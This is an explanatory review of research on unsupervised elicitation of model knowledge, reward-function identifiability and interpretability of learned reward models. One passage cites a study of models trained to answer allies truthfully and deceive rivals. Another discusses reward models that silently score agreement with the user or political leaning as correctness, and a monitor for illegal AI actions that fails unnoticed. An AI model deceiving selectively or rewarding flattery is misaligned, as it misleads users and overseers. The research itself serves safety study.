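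Wen and colleagues argue that ICM's use of mutual predictability addresses this objection. Mutual predictability does rule out arbitrary labels, which share no pattern, but it doesn't rule out labels that consistently follow Alice's opinion, because a model that has seen a few of them can predict the rest. Shrivastava and colleagues built a probe based on mutual predictability and found that it performed about as well as CCS. They explain that, in a probe, mutual predictability works much like the confidence term. They also warn that simple unsupervised methods may fail where people consistently hold a false belief and the model represents that belief prominently.

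### A preference the model cannot guess

In the cases above, the model represented the right answer but the method found something else. Wen and colleagues also designed a task that their algorithm could not solve. They imagined a user who loves poems about the sun, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems, and kept only the pairs in which exactly one poem mentioned the sun. The correct label always favoured the poem that mentioned the sun, but they told the Llama 70B model only to judge which poem was better.

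ICM did no better than random guessing. The model surely has a concept of the sun, but nothing connected it with the model's concept of a good poem. Even with a chance-level score, the labels could have coherently followed some other standard, such as rhyme or vividness, that has nothing to do with the user's taste. The user can easily fix this case by stating the preference in the prompt, but that is harder when people cannot fully describe what they want.

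### Opinions, punctuation and politics

Canavan and colleagues ran the broadest test of these weaknesses, using Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters that had no training beyond predicting text. They compared four kinds of method:

- **Prompting.** The model judges a claim with no examples, with randomly labelled examples, or with examples it labelled itself (bootstrapping).
- **Unsupervised probes.** These include CCS, PCA and, as a baseline, probes with random weights.
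- **Easy-to-hard training.** A probe learns from correct labels on an easy task, namely statements that one number is larger than another, and the researchers then apply it to the harder task.
- **Combinations.** Some probes use the CCS loss and the easy labels together, and some *ensembles* add up the scores of 128 or 256 random probes or PCA directions.

Bootstrapping stood in for ICM, which they did not run.

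The researchers used labels to set up the unsupervised probes. They chose the sign of each probe to maximise its *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. They also chose which layer of the network to read by checking where CCS worked best on ordinary maths problems. Without correct labels, the probes could have done worse.

Some of the tests added a distracting cue to GSM8K. The 8B model saw one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem, and the cue favoured one of them at random. When the cue was a statement in the prompt that a professor had given one of the two answers, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy when the cue was extra punctuation in one solution, and most stayed within 2 when it was a change of tense. A professor's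 answer is normally some evidence of what is correct, so part of the larger drop may reflect a sensible use of the prompt. However, the cue was uninformative in this dataset, so it should not have affected a good method for finding the correct solution.

The next dataset, LIAR, needed no artificial cue because its political statements have one label for factual correctness and an unrelated label for political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method mostly tracked political leaning, as it should. When the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method except the PCA ensembles matched the political labels better than the factual ones. This was true even of the probe trained on correct labels for number comparisons.

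Civil Comments, a collection of comments from news sites, gave a similar result. The prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, but the answers from every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method except bootstrapping matched the toxicity labels about as well as the sexual explicitness labels, or better. An engineer who checked only whether the answers were consistent would have had no reason to suspect this.

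### Rare failures

A developer might want to find the few harmful actions among thousands of safe ones. CCS and PCA are poorly suited to this because they first subtract the average activation of each group, "Yes" and "No".

Truth can lose its prominence merely because the examples are unbalanced. Suppose a network represents truth along one direction, with +1 for true and −1 for false. If half of the claims are true, the average for the "Yes" statements is 0 and subtracting it changes nothing. If 99% are true, the average is 0.98. Subtracting it leaves true claims at 0.02 and false ones at −1.98, and the variance along this direction is only about 0.04, compared with 1 in the balanced case. If all the claims are true, every value becomes 0 and the direction carries no information.

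The results only partly fit this argument. When Canavan and colleagues trained CCS and PCA on GSM8K solutions that were all correct, both did much worse than on a balanced set, as expected. When the solutions were all incorrect, both did as well as on the balanced set or better. The calculation predicts the same drop in performance in both cases, so the networks must have represented something about the errors that the calculation leaves out.

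A more realistic dataset, Ctrl-Z, contains sequences of ten computer commands. Some only carry out an ordinary task, while others also download and run dummy malware. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, only the probe trained on easy number comparisons exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. It reached 0.87 with the 70B model but just 0.67 with the 8B model.

Balancing safe and malicious examples would not have been enough to solve the problem. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), the researchers' own summary of the work, reports that unsupervised methods did poorly even when half of the examples were malicious, because features such as length were more prominent than maliciousness. Safe and malicious sequences had similar lengths, so sorting by length could not separate them.

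### Questions without a factual answer

Some questions have no correct answer, and a good method should give them a score in the middle. Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with political claims, such as claims about what the law on guns should be, and tested the 70B model. They measured *relative confidence*, the share of the total variance in scores that comes from the maths problems:

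relative confidence = ½ · Var(maths scores) / Var(all scores)

The formula gives maths and politics equal weight. The result is close to 1 if the political claims all get nearly the same middling score, and 0.5 if the two sets of scores have the same distribution.

Several methods ranked the maths solutions well (AUROC above 0.8), but every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method had a relative confidence below 60%. If the two sets have the same average score, 60% means the variance of the political scores is two thirds that of the maths scores. CCS failed differently, by learning to separate maths from politics. Bootstrapping ended up classing all the politically liberal answers as correct. Such labels are easy to predict from one another, and a reward model that used them would score political preference as correctness.

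The researchers acknowledge that this mixture of school maths and politics is artificial, and it made sorting by subject unusually easy. The bootstrapping result is harder to dismiss because it concerns how the model labelled the political claims themselves.

### What ensembles and easy labels recovered

The ensembles are based on the idea that if the most prominent feature is the wrong one, the right one may still be among the next few. One version weights each probe +1 if it agrees with the ensemble so far on more than half of the examples, and −1 otherwise. The other gives more weight to probes that do well on the easy labelled task.

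The PCA ensembles were the only methods that favoured factual correctness over political leaning on LIAR, but they did not fix the confusion between toxicity and sexual explicitness on Civil Comments. Rescaling the probes so that no single one dominated worsened results on the maths problems with the professor's opinion. An earlier technique, which groups similar activations and normalises each group separately, did not appreciably improve results on those problems. Combining the CCS loss with easy labels didn't solve the problem reliably either. Canavan and colleagues conclude that both ideas help only partly.

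Easy labels did much better on the malicious commands than on political facts, probably because they helped most where no other feature was more prominent than truth. They can also teach the wrong feature if it always coincides with truth in the easy examples. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) demonstrates this with models that answer allies truthfully and deceive rivals. With an ally, the true answer is always the answer the model is supposed to give, so a probe for truth and a probe for the prescribed answer are identical. A probe trained on conversations with allies had an AUROC for truth of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, so it ranked almost every true-false pair the wrong way round. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000. The labels were correct in both cases, but only the mixed set included examples in which the true answer was not the prescribed one.

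### Can better prompts or stronger models fix this?

There is some evidence that these failures come from vague prompts and weak models. Farquhar and colleagues found that the unsupervised methods did better on TruthfulQA with Chinchilla when the prompt asked for literal, carefully researched answers. ICM also does better with larger models. With 5,000 comparisons, the average RewardBench accuracy of Wen and colleagues' unsupervised reward models rose from 69% with Claude 3.5 Haiku to 79% with Claude 4 Sonnet.

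*Truth directions* may also become clearer as a network processes a text. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes in early layers mainly detect whether a sentence is affirmative or negated, while a general truth direction becomes dominant in the middle layers. On several factual tasks, probes from later layers largely agreed on this direction. They agreed less on arithmetic and some harder tasks, which is discouraging for a method meant for questions that people can't check.

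But prompts are an unreliable remedy. On LIAR and Civil Comments, most methods found the other feature even though the prompts explicitly named the desired one. Those tests used only the 8B model, so a larger one might have followed the prompt, but the 70B model still treated liberal opinions as correct answers. There is also no principled way to choose the prompt. Farquhar and colleagues could tell which wording worked best on TruthfulQA only because they had the correct answers.

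More capable models could make the problem worse. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet. Farquhar and colleagues expect more capable models to simulate such beliefs well, and the simulated beliefs would satisfy many of the same consistency rules as the model's own knowledge. Adding more rules would exclude "Banana" and "Shed", but not necessarily the beliefs of a well-informed person with a consistent bias. This is still a conjecture, and T5-FLAN-XXL's resistance to distracting features is some evidence that further training can make the intended feature easier to find.

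### A consistent score for the wrong quality

Neither Farquhar and colleagues nor Canavan and colleagues trained a reward model on the labels they obtained, but their results have fairly direct implications for doing so. Suppose a search meant to identify the more helpful of two responses instead picks the one that agrees more with the user. Opposite comparisons still get opposite labels, so the search detects no contradictions. The labels are easy to predict from one another, and a reward model trained on most of them will predict the rest. Repeating the search may well produce the same labels. A reward for a warm tone would pass all of these internal tests just as easily.

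A modest check against human judgement could also look reassuring. If the more agreeable response is the better one in 80 of 100 comparisons, a reward model that scores agreeable responses higher will be right 80% of the time and wrong whenever the two qualities conflict. Reinforcement learning then makes agreeable responses more common whether or not they are helpful, so the 80% figure no longer applies to the policy's responses.

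A reward that partly measured tone could also explain why Wen and colleagues' chat assistant did better on chat and safety but worse on maths and code. They attribute this to the human labels being better on tasks with definite answers, and the published scores do not distinguish between the two explanations.

Canavan and colleagues call such failures silent. Their example is a system that looks for illegal actions by AI that people would not notice. Nobody has correct labels for those cases, so the system could keep measuring the wrong feature until the consequences became obvious.

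## Why does a learned reward not reveal a unique goal?

A developer who fears a silent failure could try to work out what the reward favours by examining its values or the behaviour it produced. For agents that act over many steps, this can fail because very different reward functions can produce the same behaviour. This problem applies much less to a language model whose whole response gets a single score. Majority-vote and confidence rewards are also hard to interpret because they change whenever the policy does.

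### Different rewards, same behaviour

*Potential shaping* rewrites a reward without changing which policies are best. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, its *potential*, with 0 for states where the task ends. Then add the discounted change in potential to the reward for every move from a state s to a state s′:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by the discount γ. When we sum the discounted rewards over a whole attempt, the potentials of the intermediate states cancel, as the intermediate similarities do in VIP's goal-image reward, and the only potential term left is −Φ of the starting state. The total reward of every attempt from the same start therefore shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of those attempts does not change.

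Suppose an agent has to get from A to B and then to a goal, and can also wait at A or B. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.9. The potentials are 5 for A, −3 for B and 0 for the goal.

| Move | Original reward | Added by shaping | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait at A | 0 | 0.9 · 5 − 5 | −0.5 |
| A to B | 0 | 0.9 · (−3) − 5 | −7.7 |
| Wait at B | 0 | 0.9 · (−3) + 3 | 0.3 |
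| B to goal | 1 | 0.9 · 0 + 3 | 4.0 |

Under the shaped rewards, advancing from A gives a total of −7.7 + 0.9 · 4 = −4.1, while waiting there forever gives −0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = −5. Advancing is better by 0.9, the same margin as under the original reward. But anyone who read the shaped rewards one at a time would think that the designers wanted the agent to stay at A, since the reward is −7.7 for advancing and −0.5 for waiting.

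VIP's reward contains such a shaping term. A low reward for one movement is therefore weak evidence that the reward discourages that movement.

### When the ambiguity is harmless

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much ambiguity about the reward function different data sources leave. They treat a data source as a function f that turns a reward function R into data, such as the behaviour of an expert who pursues R. Even with unlimited data, a learner that sees f(R) can at best find some reward function that would have produced the same data. The remaining ambiguity is the set of transformations of R that leave f(R) unchanged.

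Whether this matters depends on the intended use, which they describe with another function g. For example, g might compute the best policy. The ambiguity is harmless if

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

The shaped reward is as good as the original for training another agent on the same chain with the same discount, but much worse for learning what the designers cared about.

The results for demonstrations depend on how the demonstrator chooses actions. An optimal demonstrator takes only the best actions. A *Boltzmann-rational* demonstrator takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(β · Q), where Q is the best total reward still achievable after that action, so it makes mistakes, but larger ones less often. For comparisons, an annotator chooses between two attempts, or fragments of attempts. A noisy annotator follows the Bradley–Terry formula, while a noiseless one always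 picks the one with the higher total reward.

| Unlimited data from | What the data leave open |
|---|---|
| An optimal demonstrator who uses every optimal action | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator | Potential shaping, and how an action's reward divides among its possible outcomes |
| Noisy comparisons of complete attempts | Shaping with the same potential at every starting state, and rewards for moves the agent can never reach |
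| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Only rewards for impossible moves |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | At least the scale of the reward, and in some environments much more |

A demonstrator's mistakes give evidence about the size of the reward because they become less frequent as the reward grows. On the chain, an optimal demonstrator goes straight to the goal whether it is worth 1 or 10. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 1 advances from A 52% of the time if the goal is worth 1 and 71% of the time if it is worth 10.

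Comparisons of fragments can determine each reward exactly because a single move can be compared with doing nothing. If P is the probability that the annotator prefers the move, the move's reward is (1/β) · log(P / (1 − P)). With β = 1, an annotator following the original reward would prefer moving from A to B over doing nothing half the time, and one following the shaped reward would almost never prefer it. Comparing complete attempts that start at A could not distinguish the two rewards, because shaping lowers every total by 5.

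Noiseless comparisons reveal only the order of outcomes, which isn't enough to choose the best action when results are uncertain. Suppose a safe option gives 1 and a gamble gives 3 or 0 with equal probability. The gamble is better on average, at 1.5. If the larger prize were 1.2 instead of 3, the order of the three outcomes would be the same, but the gamble would average 0.6 and the safe option would be better.

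With that exception, most of the data sources that Skalse and colleagues studied contain enough information to find the best policy in the environment they come from. They acknowledge that real datasets are finite and that people rarely behave exactly as modeled. They also point out that reinforcement learning often fails to find the best policy, so equivalent rewards can have different effects in practice. An agent that explores too little on the shaped chain could encounter the −7.7 several times, never reach the 4, and settle on waiting.

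### Harmless here, misleading elsewhere

Shaping cancels out only if the discount stays the same. Suppose someone trains a new agent on the shaped chain with γ = 0.85 without changing the table of rewards. Advancing then has a return of −7.7 + 0.85 · 4 = −4.3, and waiting forever has a return of −0.5 / 0.15 ≈ −3.3. The agent should wait, although the original reward still favours advancing. With potentials ten times as large, lowering the discount from 0.9 to 0.89 would be enough to cause this reversal.

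A change in how the environment responds can do the same. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) illustrates this with a slippery grid. An agent that tries to move right is equally likely to land on the square to its right, the square diagonally up and to the right, or the square diagonally down and to the right. The other directions work the same way. The table shows two reward functions that fit this example.

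| Where the agent lands | Reward function 1 | Reward function 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Directly right | 1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right | 1 | 2 |
| Directly left | −1 | 1 |
| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| Directly up or down | 0 | 0 |

Trying to move right earns an average of 1 under both functions, since (1 + 1 + 1)/3 = (−1 + 2 + 2)/3. The averages are also equal for the other directions, so an agent on the slippery grid would behave the same way under either function. If the grid stops being slippery, moving right earns 1 under one function and −1 under the other.

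Skalse and Abate prove that such reversals are possible after any change in the environment's dynamics, and after any change in the discount if actions affect what happens next. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies the same way. Under every standard model of the demonstrator, any set of rewards that the demonstrations cannot distinguish spans the full distance of 1 in the changed environment, however small the change. This matters for rewards learned in a simulator and then used on a real robot.

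These are worst cases, and a network trained on real data may be unlikely to learn a reward function as contrived as the one that penalises landing directly to the right. Skalse and Abate also note that restricting the possible reward functions reduces the problem. For example, if the reward can depend only on the state and the action, it cannot vary between the outcomes of one action as it does on the grid. But the restriction helps only if the true reward has that form too.

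They also examine what happens when the learner's model of the demonstrator is wrong. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality with the wrong β still recovers the correct ranking of policies, because the error only rescales the reward. If only the best policy matters, the demonstrator just has to take every action sometimes and the best ones most often. A learner that assumes a perfectly optimal demonstrator is not robust to any error in that assumption.

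None of these models is robust to errors about the demonstrator's discount or the environment. Even a tiny error can put the learned reward 0.5 or more away from the true one, a distance Skalse and Abate describe as very large. They cite extensive research suggesting that people do not discount at a constant rate, so a learner that assumes they do will probably always be somewhat wrong about human demonstrators.

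Small errors in observing the behaviour can also reverse the conclusion, because a demonstrator with an extremely weak preference acts almost exactly like one with the opposite preference. Considering only reward functions above a certain size does not solve this, because shaping can make the rewards larger without making the preference stronger.

Rewards learned from video also depend on assumptions about demonstrators, such as that later frames are closer to success. The theorems do not directly cover these methods, but they are a reason to retest a video-based reward whenever the robot or its surroundings change.

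### Why language models are mostly a different case

When a whole response earns one score, the task has a single step, from the prompt x to a finished response y. The finished response is a terminal state, so its potential is 0, and shaping reduces to

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + γ · 0 − Φ(x) = r(x, y) − Φ(x)

A learned reward does not reveal a unique goal because adding the same constant to the reward for every response to a given prompt changes neither the preferences between those responses nor the best policy under a KL penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper that introduced the DPO training method, calls two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by such a constant. For example, a reward model that gives two responses scores of 2 and 1 is equivalent to one that gives them −5 and −6. GRPO removes the constant when it subtracts the group's average reward.

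This leaves very little ambiguity. For a single prompt, the differences between scores have a definite meaning, and we could recover them from enough comparisons. But we cannot compare scores across prompts, so a score of 2 on one question and −5 on another doesn't mean the model handled the first better.

In principle, even the policy would reveal them. Rearranging the formula for the optimal policy gives

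r(x, y) = β · log(π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β · log Z(x)

The last term is the constant for that prompt. In the earlier example with β = 0.5, training raised the probability of answer A from 60% to about 92% and lowered B's from 40% to about 8%. Multiplying the difference between the two log ratios by β gives 0.5 · (0.42 + 1.58) = 1, which is the difference in reward between A and B. But real training stops far short of this optimum, so the same calculation on a real model gives the reward for which that model would be optimal, which can be very different from the reward used in training.

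Potential shaping therefore explains little of why rewards for whole responses are hard to interpret. Much of the difficulty comes from limited data. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) points out that two reward functions can lead to identical outputs during training but very different behaviour when the inputs change. A reward for helpfulness and a reward for agreeing with the user are not equivalent in the DPO sense, and one prompt where they rank the responses differently would tell them apart. But the developer may not have such a prompt, or may lack a trustworthy judgement about it.

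The other cause is that a reward model is a large neural network. Someone could know every score it gives and still have no short description of the property it measures.

Shaping becomes relevant again if each token has its own reward. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) treat the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. Each partial response can then have its own potential, and without discounting the added terms cancel as before. Suppose the three tokens of a response have rewards of 0, 0 and 1. With potentials of 0 for the prompt, 5 after the first token, −3 after the second and 0 at the end, the rewards become 5, −8 and 4, which also sum to 1. On a chart of these new rewards, the second token would look like a serious mistake.

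One particular shaped reward is useful, however. Rafailov and colleagues show that for an optimal policy, the log ratio of each token satisfies

β · log(π_opt / π_ref) = r + V(next state) − V(current state)

where V is the expected future reward, adjusted for the KL penalty. A token gets a high value if it improves the prospects of the response, even when the original reward comes only at the end. The log ratios can therefore help locate the step where a response went wrong, but they don't show how the original reward was spread across the tokens.

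The slippery-grid problem does not arise in plain text generation, because adding the same token to the same text always produces the same result. It can arise when a model works as an agent, because a website or user may respond differently to the same action.

### A reward that changes with the policy

Everything so far assumes a fixed reward function, but a majority-vote reward can change during training. He et al. write it as rₖ, where k is the training iteration. A response that answers 15 gets no reward while most responses answer 12. If the majority later shifts to 15, the same text gets a reward of 1. Confidence rewards also change, because their formulas contain the policy's probabilities.

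*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) points out that when a model rewards itself according to its own log-likelihoods, the policy and the reward develop together, whereas usually a teacher labels data for a student. No single function of prompts and responses therefore describes the reward such a model was trained on.

Sampling noise explains only part of the movement. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) tracked problems that the model did not train on and found that wrong majority answers became correct about three times as often as resampling alone would produce. This is encouraging for accuracy, but it means that the votes at the start of training are a poor guide to what the reward favours later. Training on verified answers still produced more accurate majorities on those problems.

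A changing reward can also make the result depend on chance. Suppose a model answers 12 half of the time and 15 the other half. The answer that wins the first vote rises to 73% probability after one full update with β = 1, and with nine rollouts it then has a 93% chance of winning the next vote. Two runs with the same model, question and rule can therefore settle on different answers, even though the rule favours neither.

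Developers can still inspect the reward. The rule for computing it stays the same, so a developer who saves the policy and its sampled responses at each step can reconstruct every reward exactly. But rewards from step 100 may not show how responses are rewarded at step 500, and the rule specifies only agreement or confidence.

### What a frozen reward settles

Developers can avoid the problem by fixing the reward before training, as Shafayat and colleagues did with the original model's majority answers. They concluded from that experiment that updating the labels may often bring little benefit. With fixed labels, the reward is a list of questions and answers that anyone can read.

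It is less clear what the list measures. Both sources of error that Wang and colleagues found in majority votes, the model's usual mistakes and unlucky samples, can affect the stored answers. Because the labels are frozen, a mistake caused by an unlucky sample is repeated in every pass through the data, whereas new votes would give the correct answer more chances to win.

The list also has no entries for new questions. A separate reward model can score them, and its weights stay fixed after it is trained. *ConsistRM* (2026) describes a method that falls between a frozen reward and one that keeps changing. Its judge learns from pseudo-labels that combine its current verdicts with verdicts from earlier iterations. The earlier verdicts make the labels more stable, but all the verdicts still come from the judge itself.

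Researchers can test a fixed reward model, but they still have to find out how it generalises from its training labels. If a coherence search produced those labels, they may all be backwards, because reversing every label can satisfy the same consistency rules. A fixed reward can also be easier to exploit, as Zhao and colleagues found when they used a frozen copy of the original model to score confidence.

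### Objective, reward function and policy

A system's "goal" can mean the objective used in training, the reward function, or whatever explains the trained policy's behaviour, and each meaning leaves different questions unanswered.

| Level | What a developer can know | What remains ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | The rule, such as rewarding agreement | Which of the policies that satisfy the rule training will produce |
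| Reward function | Its scores on the examples tested | Its scores elsewhere, and the property behind them |
| Policy | Its responses to the prompts tested | Its behaviour elsewhere, and the reason for it |

A majority-voting objective is ambiguous because a model that answers "1" to every question satisfies it as fully as one that solves every problem. Freezing the votes removes most of this ambiguity on the training questions. A learned reward function can still depend on something unexpected. For example, one gridworld reward tracked goals that were absent from the maze.

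The policy can be ambiguous even when the objective and the reward are not. Suppose a fixed list contains the correct answers to 1,000 multiplication problems. The objective and the reward are then completely known for those problems, but a model can earn full reward either by learning to multiply or by memorising the answers. We could tell which it had done only by testing it on new problems.

Rafailov and colleagues show that any language model is optimal for some token-level reward, even a model that has never had any reinforcement learning. Inferring a reward that fits a model's behaviour is therefore not evidence that the model pursues that reward.

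A more cautious approach is to estimate a range of possible rewards. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel et al., 2025) infers a probability distribution over reward functions from a language model's behaviour and narrows it with successive rounds of evidence. The remaining uncertainty helps to expose misleading shortcuts and identify unfamiliar prompts on which the inferred reward can't be trusted. Training a model with the refined reward reduced toxicity about as much as the ground-truth process did. This is good evidence that the inferred reward is useful for reducing toxicity, but any other reward function with the same effect on training would have passed the test too.

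## What have interpretability tools shown about reward models?

A trained reward network can give sensible scores for the wrong reasons. *Interpretability* tools, methods for working out how a neural network computes its output, can help researchers look for those reasons. The experiments below mostly examined networks trained on human preferences or on the true reward, not on label-free signals.

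The same tools can be applied to label-free rewards that use a reward network, such as one that scores progress from video or is trained on coherent labels. A majority-vote reward has no network to inspect, and its formula is already known. Findings specific to one model, such as which words it scores highly, do not transfer to these networks. But if a network trained on the exact true reward can still learn a shortcut, there is little reason to expect a network trained on a looser signal to avoid one.

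### A shortcut in a simple maze

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, give two reasons to examine the reward as well as the policy. First, when a policy behaves badly, examining the reward can help show whether the reward is wrong or the policy learned poorly from a good one. Second, a goal can be simpler than the behaviour that achieves it. For example, a passenger who doesn't know the city can predict that the car will reach the airport without being able to predict the driver's turns.

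They made the learning problem as easy as possible by training each reward network on the true rewards for an expert policy's moves. In their first environment, an agent walks across an 11-by-11 grid to a goal block in the top left or bottom right corner. The agent earns a reward of 1 when it covers the block and 0 otherwise. The network receives one image from before each move and one from after. To apply the true rule, the network would have to find the block in the first image and check whether the agent covers it in the second.

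The researchers computed a *saliency map*, which shows how much the predicted reward changes when each pixel changes slightly. Nearly all the sensitivity was in the second image, so the network could not be using the true rule. They guessed that it had learned to output 1 when no goal block is visible and 0 when one is. The two rules agree throughout the training data because the agent hides the block by standing on it.

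They then tested the guess with images they had made by hand.

| Situation after the move | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| No goal block exists | 0 | About 1 |
| The agent covers one of two goal blocks | 1 | About 0 |
| Many goal blocks are visible | 1 | Far below 0 |

These results confirm that the network had learned the wrong rule, but the rule still worked in a new environment with goal blocks in both corners. There, the learned reward was about 0 when the agent covered a block and slightly negative when it did not. Policies trained on it performed almost as well as those trained on the true reward. The learned reward apparently falls as more blocks become visible, so covering one of two blocks still earns more than covering neither.

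Michaud and colleagues also describe an environment in which the rule would fail completely. If touching some object removed every goal block, an agent following the learned reward would go to that object and receive zero true reward.

### What a saliency map leaves out

The same researchers trained networks to predict when a player scores a point in two Atari games. They blurred one region of the screen at a time and recorded how much the predicted reward changed. In Breakout, the most important region was usually around the ball. In Seaquest, a submarine game, it was the score display.

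Seaquest updates the displayed score when it gives the reward, whereas Breakout updates it one step later. The Seaquest network could therefore predict the reward by detecting a change in the digits, without learning anything about submarines. A network that learns to order video frames could similarly rely on a clock if the recordings showed one.

As the maps had suggested, removing the score display made the Seaquest network's output much noisier and did not change the Breakout network's. The researchers also trained policies on the learned reward and on the true reward, with and without the display. The last column gives the learned-reward policy's game score as a share of the true-reward policy's.

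| Game | Score display | Policy trained on true reward | Policy trained on learned reward | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Shown | 360 | 142 | 39% |
| Breakout | Removed | 259 | 90 | 35% |
| Seaquest | Shown | 1,746 | 712 | 41% |
| Seaquest | Removed | 934 | 540 | 58% |

The maps did not predict these results. Without its most important input, the Seaquest reward came closer to the true reward's performance. The Breakout reward depended on a sensible feature but performed no better than the Seaquest reward. The paper gives only one number for each setting, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

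A saliency map shows which inputs change a reward model's output, but a policy's behaviour depends on how the rewards for different outcomes compare. Suppose a reward function gives three outcomes 1.00, 0.99 and 0. Multiplying all three rewards by 100 changes the output greatly but leaves the first outcome the best. Lowering the first reward by 0.02 hardly changes the output but makes the second outcome the best. Michaud and colleagues call their methods conservative because the methods highlight major differences along with many irrelevant ones. They add that the methods can also miss problems, giving engineers a false sense of security.

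### Simplifying a reward before reading it

Potential shaping can make a simple reward look complicated, but it can also make a complicated one easier to read. In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) search for the potential that gives the most readable equivalent reward, then plot that reward. Their program needs only the reward function's outputs, so it works with any kind of network.

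One measure of readability is the average size of the rewards, which is low when most moves earn almost nothing. The other is the average change from one reward to the next, which is low when the reward varies smoothly over time.

We can apply the first measure to the earlier chain in which an agent goes from A to B to a goal, with a discount of 0.9 and equal weight on all four moves.

| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward | Equivalent reward with the smallest average size |
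|---|---|---|---|
| Wait at A | 0 | −0.5 | −0.09 |
| A to B | 0 | −7.7 | 0 |
| Wait at B | 0 | 0.3 | −0.10 |
| B to goal | 1 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Average size | 0.25 | 3.13 | 0.05 |

The simplified reward is much easier to read than the shaped one, and it no longer seems to favour staying at A. However, it looks like a penalty for delay, while the original looks like a prize for reaching the goal. Both rank the agent's policies the same way, so simplification can't establish which description the designers had in mind.

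On 10-by-10 grids, the method largely preserved a plain reward for reaching a goal square. It also recovered something close to that reward after the researchers disguised it with three kinds of shaping, one of them random.

Rewards learned by a network were harder to simplify. Those learned from simulated preference comparisons still looked very noisy after simplification, although the goal square was somewhat easier to see. Rewards inferred from demonstrations were even further from the true reward. In a task where a car must climb a hill, simplification made the learned rewards clearer but left noise in them.

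Jenner and Gleave conclude that the remaining noise probably reflects real errors in the learned rewards, because the same procedure produced clean results from shaped versions of the car task's true reward. The method can therefore help distinguish harmless complexity from mistakes.

### Comparing two courses of action

Another approach explains a reward function through contrasting examples. In *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024), the user sees part of an agent's path and an alternative path from the same starting point, with the average reward for each. If a car earns 4 for driving straight and 2 for swerving towards the next lane, the user can guess that the reward function penalises swerving.

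The user would learn little from most random alternatives, so a search algorithm scores them on six criteria. It favours pairs that differ greatly in reward but little in actions. It also favours short paths, starting points where the choice of action matters, alternatives a trained policy might plausibly take, and examples unlike those the user has already seen.

The researchers tested the method on a reward learned from 1,000 demonstrations in a small simulated building, where an agent rescues people from a fire. A neural network stood in for the human user. It learned from 800 explanations, each described by 46 hand-written features such as the average distance to an object, and then predicted the rewards for new paths.

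Explanations from the best search algorithm were much more useful than random ones. However, the correlation between predicted and actual rewards was at most 0.60, so the predictions accounted for no more than about 36% of the variation. Wehner and colleagues suggest several causes, including too few examples and noise in the reward function. They tested one reward in one environment, and a network that can weigh 46 features at once is a poor guide to what a person would understand.

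### A reward built from named features

Conversations, which language reward models take as input, are harder to alter by hand than images of a small grid, so researchers look for meaningful features in the models' activations. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduces SARM, a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of such features.

A *sparse autoencoder* is an extra network that turns activations x into a much longer list of features z, nearly all of them zero:

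z = TopK(W · (x − b))

W and b are learned, while TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. The autoencoder learns to reconstruct x from z as accurately as possible. Because so few features are active at once, each tends to represent something specific. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, whose activations have 4,096 numbers, SARM uses 65,536 features and allows 192 to be active at once.

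The researchers trained the autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of the model, taken at the last token of each sentence so that the features would reflect the meaning of the sentence as a whole. They then discarded the layers above the middle, froze the part of the autoencoder that computes z, and trained the rest on about 80,000 human preferences. The reward is

r = Σᵢ wᵢ · zᵢ

where wᵢ is the weight of feature i. To name the features, GPT-4o read texts that activated each one and described what they had in common.

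| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| Calculations and programming | +0.00080 |
| Ethical considerations | +0.00071 |
| Derogatory and offensive | −0.00083 |
| Harmful actions and advice | −0.00088 |

The formula accounts exactly for each score because the reward contains only these terms. The names are less precise. For example, one of the three sample texts for "ethical considerations" is a routine offer to answer further questions, and one for "derogatory and offensive" is a mild joke about tourists in a bar.

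The researchers also increased the weight of the feature most closely associated with safety. Scores rose clearly for the preferred responses to safety questions and stayed about the same for other responses. The formula guarantees that changing a weight affects only responses in which the feature is active, so the result shows that this feature was active mainly in the preferred responses to safety questions.

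This design did not reduce accuracy. SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a benchmark of response comparisons, while a conventional reward model based on a Llama model of the same size scored 71.8. Replacing the trained autoencoder with a random one lowered SARM's score to 68.4, so the learned features contributed to its accuracy.

### Removing a preference for formatting

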